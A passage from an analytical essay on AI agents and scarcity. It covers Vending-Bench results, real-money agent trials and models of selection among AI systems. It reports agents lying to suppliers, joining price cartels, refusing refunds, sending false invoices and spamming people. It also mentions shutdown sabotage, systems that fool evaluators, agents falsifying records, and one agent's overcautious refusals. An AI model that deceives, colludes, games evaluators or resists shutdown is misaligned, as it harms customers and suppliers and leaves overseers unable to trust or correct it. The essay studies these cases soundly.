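The patterns are also short-lived. They mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than how things have gone over time. In Hanson's account, fear holds farmers to their norms for a lifetime. A reaction that fades when the subject changes might make an agent cut corners on one task, but it could hardly sustain a lasting commitment such as religious devotion.

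### A vending machine and $500

Vending-Bench, the test in which Claude never reread its diary, shows what agents do with a limited balance over months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers on the web and orders from them by email, and another language model writes their replies. A helper model does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Sales depend on the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

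Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and totaled its cash and unsold stock, valued at cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini $907, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. Every model failed in some runs. The lowest total in any run was $157, so no agent lost everything, though some may have had little cash.

In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly treated an order as delivered and told its helper to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived. It also wrongly treated ten days without sales as the failure of the business. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to executives who didn't exist and gave notice that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

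Backlund and Petersson put the word "stressed" in quotation marks, though the messages read like those of a panicking owner. Sonnet wasn't poor, however, since each of its five runs finished with at least $476, more than 95% of the business's starting value. If all of that had been cash, it would have paid the fee for nearly eight months.

The crisis began with a simple error about a delivery. The model's later behavior looks more like inheritance, because a planner that had made the same error would have waited a few days for the goods and would not have called the FBI about $2. On Marks and colleagues' account, the model was producing what a desperate owner would plausibly write next. It was responding to a story of ruin that it had written itself, and hardly at all to its actual balance.

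Sonnet handled a real shortage of cash much better. In its most successful run, it asked a supplier, citing its "current financial constraints", to change its order to 60 cans of Red Bull for $117. This was ordinary planning, based on how many cans it had left, how fast they sold and the fact that they earned more than any other product. Sonnet had partly caused the shortage by continuing to order new goods when it could have used the stock already in storage.

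Other runs ended with agents sending fewer emails, no longer restocking and letting days pass while the fee reduced their money. o3-mini did well early on, then had long periods in which it did little except wait for the next day. That the agent lost track of its task is a simpler explanation than something like human despair. Memory limits don't seem to explain the failures, because they didn't cluster around the time when the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up.

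### Newer agents are richer and less honest

Andon Labs also made *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, so it would go bankrupt after about 260 days if it did nothing. Under its instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

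Scores and conduct in late September 2026 looked like this, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
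| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected cartels |

Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best of these scores. At the low end, Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35.

*AutoVend (2026)*, another vending-machine benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The agents' messages and reasoning are more useful. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. On day 200 of another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old supplier's price list.

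The agent lied on both day 6 and day 200, though it was probably much richer by day 200. The lies fit calculated profit-seeking far better than desperation, because a lower price helps at any balance and the balance was the only measure of success in its instructions.

Even the language of hardship is unreliable evidence of hardship in these agents. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then decided against it because "every dollar matters". The model averaged $8,017, more than either rival in the comparison. A poor shopkeeper might say the same thing out of need, but for Opus 4.6 it was a fair summary of the scoring rule.

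Conduct changed most when the model changed. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Both began each game with $500, so starting wealth can't explain the difference, and training most likely does. But Opus 5.5 still deceived its suppliers. If Anthropic did train it to avoid price-fixing, that training apparently didn't make it honest in business generally, which is the kind of narrow result Lindsey describes.

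The agent's name may also weaken the designed character. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 call the agent Charles Paxton, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaves worse under other names. Nobody seems to have rerun the simulated year with an agent called Claude. If that agent told fewer lies at the same balance, the name would affect its honesty more than the money does.

### Agents with real money

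At first, agents in real shops had the opposite fault. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's vending agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite frequent human help. One offered credits for its happy-hour price, which amounted to a loan on terrible terms. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices where an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

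These agents did not start refusing people well before the end, though we would expect that if shrinking funds made agents stingy. Either the balance had little effect on them or their training to be helpful outweighed it. They are a good example of a designed character persisting where it did harm.

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI agents $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

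The false invoices don't seem to have come from financial desperation, as a business owner's might. Together, the seven agents spent only about $360 of their initial $2,100 on purchases. Qwen changed its methods because it could no longer send email, and there is no sign that it was running out of money. The company also spent about $2,800 on running the models, more than the agents had between them, so they can't have been covering their own running costs. They paid nothing for the time they slept, whereas an em who slept for 40 hours at full speed would owe for 40 hours of hardware.

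In December 2026 Andon Labs published a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales, but it spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses made eleven sales and lost about $203 each, and Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each.

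Astra may have spent little because it was too cautious to get much done, rather than because it was thrifty. Faisal notes that it also refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that had left its $1,000 in the bank would probably have beaten all fifteen. The agent that lost the most, which printed same-day funeral programmes, finished $503 down, with about half its money left. Losing the rest would have had no effect on the model behind it.

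## Competition among AI systems as a substitute for evolved responses

Those losses would have mattered if they had determined which of the agents running the fifteen businesses were copied. Suppose Andon Labs had shut down the agents that lost the most, started new ones from the instructions and notes of those that lost the least, and repeated this for years. Wasteful agents would have become rare without anyone scanning a brain, even if no agent ever feared poverty.

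The best argument that emulation is unnecessary is that competition could in principle give AI systems a reaction to scarcity similar to the human one, whatever the systems were like at the start. The human reaction arose partly through the same process, because ancestors who reacted badly to scarcity left fewer descendants. A brain emulation would have the human reaction from its first day, whereas AI systems would have to acquire theirs, but they could go through many rounds of competition in the time people take to raise a child.

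### What selection requires

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires genes or brains. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three and therefore evolve to be selfish and hungry for power.

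Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in some industry check whether a purchase is worth the money before they make it. They cost less to run, so in each round their owners make 5% more copies of them than of other agents. If *p* is the share of agents with the habit and *s* is their advantage, each round multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by 1 + *s*. After *t* rounds:

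*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) = (1 + *s*)ᵗ × *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)

| Rounds of copying | Share of agents with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99% |

As with the devout ems that employers copied twice as often, the population changes although no individual does.

How long this takes depends on what counts as a round. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and release as one round, which they estimate takes three months to a year. At four rounds a year, the habit would reach half the agents in about 24 years. If a firm compared its agents' instructions every night and kept the most profitable ones, the habit could reach half its agents in about three months.

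Selection can favour saving even when saving lowers the average number of copies. Suppose two lineages each consist of agents that share the same software. The reckless lineage spends everything it earns on new copies. It grows 20% in nine rounds out of ten, but in the tenth a software fault stops its income and it loses 90% of its agents. The careful lineage keeps a reserve, so it grows only 10% in a good round but loses only 30% in a bad one. The reckless lineage has higher average growth, 9% a round against 6%, but after ten rounds it has shrunk by almost half, while the careful one has grown by about 65%.

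Lo and Zhao build their model on this principle because copies of one AI model share weights and infrastructure and can all fail together. An AI population could therefore become cautious about money for much the same reason that farmers keep seed corn, even if no agent understands why.

Variation is the condition for natural selection that software meets least easily. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a model's weights exactly produces no evolution, since the copies have no differences for selection to act on. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that digital error correction would make errors in a stored AI mind extremely unlikely. For selection, a million copies of one model are therefore more like one individual than a population.

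Developers create variation when they train new models, but only a few companies make the leading ones, so selection has few variants to act on. The instructions and saved notes that agents work from vary much more, and a firm can copy them at almost no cost. Thrift might therefore spread first through this text. It would reach the models' weights later if developers trained new models on the records of successful agents.

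### Hanson on digital minds

Hanson came to this idea through a worry about human culture. He thinks the world's dominant culture suffers from cultural drift, his term for change in norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive. Compared with a few centuries ago, there are fewer distinct cultures, they change faster, and bad norms rarely destroy the societies that hold them. He thinks falling fertility is one result, and expects a shrinking population to nearly halt innovation for centuries.

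*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, an Overcoming Bias post that was online by December 2025, considers whether ems or human-level AIs would have the same trouble. It predicts much stronger selection among them. If regulators allow free copying and wages fall to subsistence, poverty, disease and war could destroy digital minds as easily as they once destroyed our ancestors. A reader asked whether disease would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. It may well be, but poverty alone would be enough to make selection strong.

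Hanson is less confident about cultural variety. He thinks cheap communication would push digital minds toward a single world culture, though different groups might handle the arrival of such minds differently. He also sees no reason for digital minds to drift less than people do, if they inherit people's mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. His hope therefore depends mainly on strong selection, which achieves nothing if every digital mind shares one culture.

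In a later post, on Overcoming Bias by June 2026, Hanson calls digital minds the most likely cure for cultural drift but says they will probably come too late. He estimates that about 70 years' worth of innovation remains before the long pause, measured at past rates of progress rather than in calendar years. On whether we will achieve full human-level AI or emulation by then, he writes, "Most likely we won't by this deadline". His outlook is still more hopeful than in 2019, when he put human-level AI at least a century away.

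This forecast looks far too pessimistic. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in September 2026. GPT-4 was released only three and a half years earlier. A reader of Hanson's post observed that today's AIs already resemble human intelligence, except that they lack bodies and long-term learning. Either gap could be hard to close, but it would be surprising if closing them took as much innovation as the world has produced since the 1950s.

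By July 2026 Hanson was slightly more optimistic about the politics, though not the technology. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life seem to mind less if it controls the lives of AIs. Competition for profit might then shape AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He says this could be prevented if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws requiring "aligned" AI, which would tie it to human culture. A written constitution such as Claude's also ties AI to human culture, on a smaller scale.

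In *The End Of Culture*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the most promising cures for drift replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering, so he doesn't object to deliberate control as such. He could still consistently oppose strict alignment because it would steer AI toward present human norms, which he thinks are the problem.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model mathematically how competition for copies might affect an economy. In their model, a firm runs one machine, made up of hardware and the software that controls it. The firm chooses how much electricity *e* to supply, and the machine produces *f*(*e*) units of output. The software puts the first *h* units into new machines, loads a copy of itself onto each, and uses the rest for consumer goods. The number *h* is a fixed property of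 the software.

In an efficient economy, *h* is 1, so each machine replaces itself once. If a machine's total output is 3, people get the other 2 units. Suppose a programming error creates a few machines with an *h* of 1.05. Each gives people 1.95 units, a drop hardly anyone would notice. But each also makes 5% more copies than an ordinary machine, the same advantage the thrifty agents had.

Machines that copy themselves too much may spread or die out, depending on what buyers can find out about them. If buyers can identify the software exactly, the price of these machines can fall to zero. Their owners then have no reason to supply electricity for making more, and the machines die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, they pay the same for all of them and give them all the same electricity. The machines that copy themselves fastest then take over, until all output goes into machines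 and people have nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes prove that even fairly good inspection does not prevent this. In their model, buyers see how many machines the seller's machine built, with some random error, and even a very small error leads to the same disaster. Their argument compares the advantage of a small deviation with the chance of detecting it. Suppose the observation can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer toward those limits. Buyers will then detect one in eight machines that make 5% too many copies, and if they scrap those, that kind dies out. They will detect only one in 200 machines that make 1% too many, so that kind still grows by about 0.5% a round.

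The proof requires the largest errors to be very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the 1% deviation one time in twenty, and scrapping what they detected would eliminate the deviation. So the model is good evidence that markets can miss small deviations, but weaker evidence that they can't prevent catastrophe.

The winning machines need no desire to survive and no reaction to poverty. They work all the time and consume nothing, like an extreme version of Hanson's farmers, but they have no beliefs about whether that is a good way to live.

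Today's language models don't decide how much of their earnings to spend on making more copies of themselves. The use of AI to train AI, which Ely and Szentes mention, comes closer to their model. An AI that writes training data for its successor could pass on some of its habits, and developers might overlook a small bias in that data much as buyers overlook the 1% deviation.

### Developers as breeders

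Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated, in the sense that people control their reproduction. Their example is GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by competing in the wild. Developers choose which models to train and release, and customers influence that choice through what they buy.

Domestication meets all of Lewontin's conditions and can still produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or refusing to breed from them. They also bred fighting dogs, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety. The result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks can infer selfish AI from Lewontin's conditions only by tacitly assuming that nobody is guiding the selection.

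They add that, unlike in ordinary evolution, useful features can spread between AI lineages because companies borrow ideas from each other, and engineers can redesign a system instead of waiting for small variations. Competition can also reward caution. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

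If they are right, selection among AI systems produces thrift only where the selector benefits from it. An owner who pays for an agent's purchases will prefer one that spends carefully. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model uses more tokens, so it has less reason to make the model frugal unless customers compare their bills. Developers also have reason to reward persistence at a difficult task but not resistance to shutdown. The two may be hard to separate in a model that sabotages a shutdown mechanism to finish its work.

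Breeders can only select for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that nobody fully understands how neural networks work, but point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity. However, they also note that some of those crops, such as potatoes, unexpectedly turned poisonous.

Lo and Zhao calculate that stricter control can produce worse behaviour when a developer's tests are unreliable. In their example, a system that genuinely helps people loses 10% of its copies, and one that only appears to help loses 15%. Evaluators misclassify one in ten of the systems that don't try to fool them, and reduce the copies of any system they judge to be selfish. If the reduction is 10%, openly selfish systems do best. At 30%, systems that really help do best. At 90%, those that only appear to help do best, because they always pass, whereas a helpful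 system that fails by mistake loses nearly all its copies.

Boudry and Friederich consider systems that deceive their evaluators, and object that a system must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. That objection doesn't apply to Lo and Zhao's example, because a fake needs no intentions, only a difference from the others that evaluators happen to like.

Human control might also end. Boudry and Friederich use the term "feral" for AIs that copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources, and they agree with Hendrycks that such AIs would be very dangerous. Lo and Zhao estimate how quickly good behaviour could disappear afterwards if people no longer rewarded it. If helping people leaves a system with 5% fewer copies in each round, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after fifty rounds, or 12.5 years at four rounds a year.

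### A market that changes with its workers

Hanson treats the market as a test that AI cultures must pass. Mike Randolph objects to this in a comment on Overcoming Bias, which he directed and reviewed and an AI helped write. He argues that the test would keep changing because AI cultures would reshape the markets, products and habits that select among them. He compares selection to a river cutting a canyon, which ends up with a shape that nobody intended.

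Hadfield and Koh describe one way this could happen. An AI agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought, because one type may work best with its own kind, while another may profit by exploiting the first. Suppose trusting agents earn 5% more than wary ones when most agents are trusting, and 5% less when most are wary. Then whichever type is more common at first will take over.

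This weakens the claim that selection will adapt AI systems to scarcity regardless of their initial traits. For traits such as trust, the starting point can decide the outcome, and current models start from human writing and assistant training. The advantage of thrift depends less on what other agents do, since an agent that gets the same result for less money does better in almost any market.

### Whom the competition would serve

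In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar competitive pressure but think it would be disastrous for people. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well mainly because they need human participation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want.

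If AIs do the work, workers no longer earn wages for it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it. This can happen even if no AI seeks power. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

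Kulveit and colleagues agree with Hanson that very harmful customs tended to disappear because communities that adopted them failed in competition with others. But this selection protected people only because the customs needed humans to carry them. A culture carried mainly by AIs could ruin people and still spread.

A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that his use of the word "adaptive" hides the possibility that an AI culture may be good at spreading, or at making money for its owner, without being good for the people around it. Hanson says he can't see why adaptive AI cultures would soon exterminate humans, and that people can't thrive on their present path anyway. He also wants all our descendants to flourish, and he counts AIs among them.

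So they disagree partly about whether a thriving AI civilisation would be a success if people had little place in it. On the factual question, Kulveit and colleagues have the better argument, because competition for copies doesn't by itself protect those who can't compete. Lo and Zhao find one exception. Helping people works as insurance if people respond to a widespread failure by repairing the systems that helped them. But if failures occur in 2% of rounds and helping reduces a system's copies by 20%, this incentive favours helping at most a tenth of the time. It weakens as AI systems learn to repair themselves, and eventually disappears.

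### Thrift without religion

Competition to be copied would probably make AI agents careful with money and persistent at profitable work. If the agents controlled their own copying, competition would also favour those that avoided shutdown. But finding these traits wouldn't prove that selection had produced them. According to a separate argument, which Boudry and Friederich set aside, money and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable planner might value both without any history of competition.

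Selection for thrift also differs from selection for a response to poverty. If agents earn barely enough to keep running in every round, those that are always thrifty do best. Selection cannot shape what an agent does when it is rich, because no agent ever is. An agent that received a windfall would follow whatever habits training had left, like the simulated townspeople in Pokhara who kept nearly all of theirs in the bank. AI agents would need to go through both good times and bad to evolve the kind of switch Hanson attributes to humans, which responds to plenty and danger.

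The values of a population of AI systems could still follow the economy. In a boom, wasteful agents would survive and multiply, and in a slump they would disappear. But this requires rounds of copying, whereas a person or a brain emulation can react to a pay cut the same day.

Competition is less likely to produce religion. Groups of AI agents whose members insured one another, as Chen's devout households did, might well outcompete others. But prayer and fasting help sustain such insurance largely because people can't inspect each other's minds. Agents could check each other's records instead. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might learn to erase or falsify their records. If they did, displays of loyalty that require sacrifice could become useful again. Something that worked like a religion might then spread, but competition wouldn't require it to include a god.

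Honour has a similar history. A reputation for avenging insults is valuable where courts are weak, because it discourages thieves. An AI agent can get much of the same protection without feeling insulted, by refusing to deal again with anyone who cheated it.

Nostalgia for leisure is the response least likely to evolve among AI systems. In Hanson's theory, it is left over from forager life and never helped anyone farm better. An em would have it because copying a brain copies such leftovers along with everything useful. In AI systems, any taste for leisure picked up from human writing would be a disadvantage, and at 5% a round, competition would remove most of it within fifty rounds.

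Useless traits can still spread among AI systems if people enjoy passing them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was volatile, defensive and sometimes hostile, traits that did not make Bing cheaper to run. But users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1, now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting, though developers usually train their products not to.
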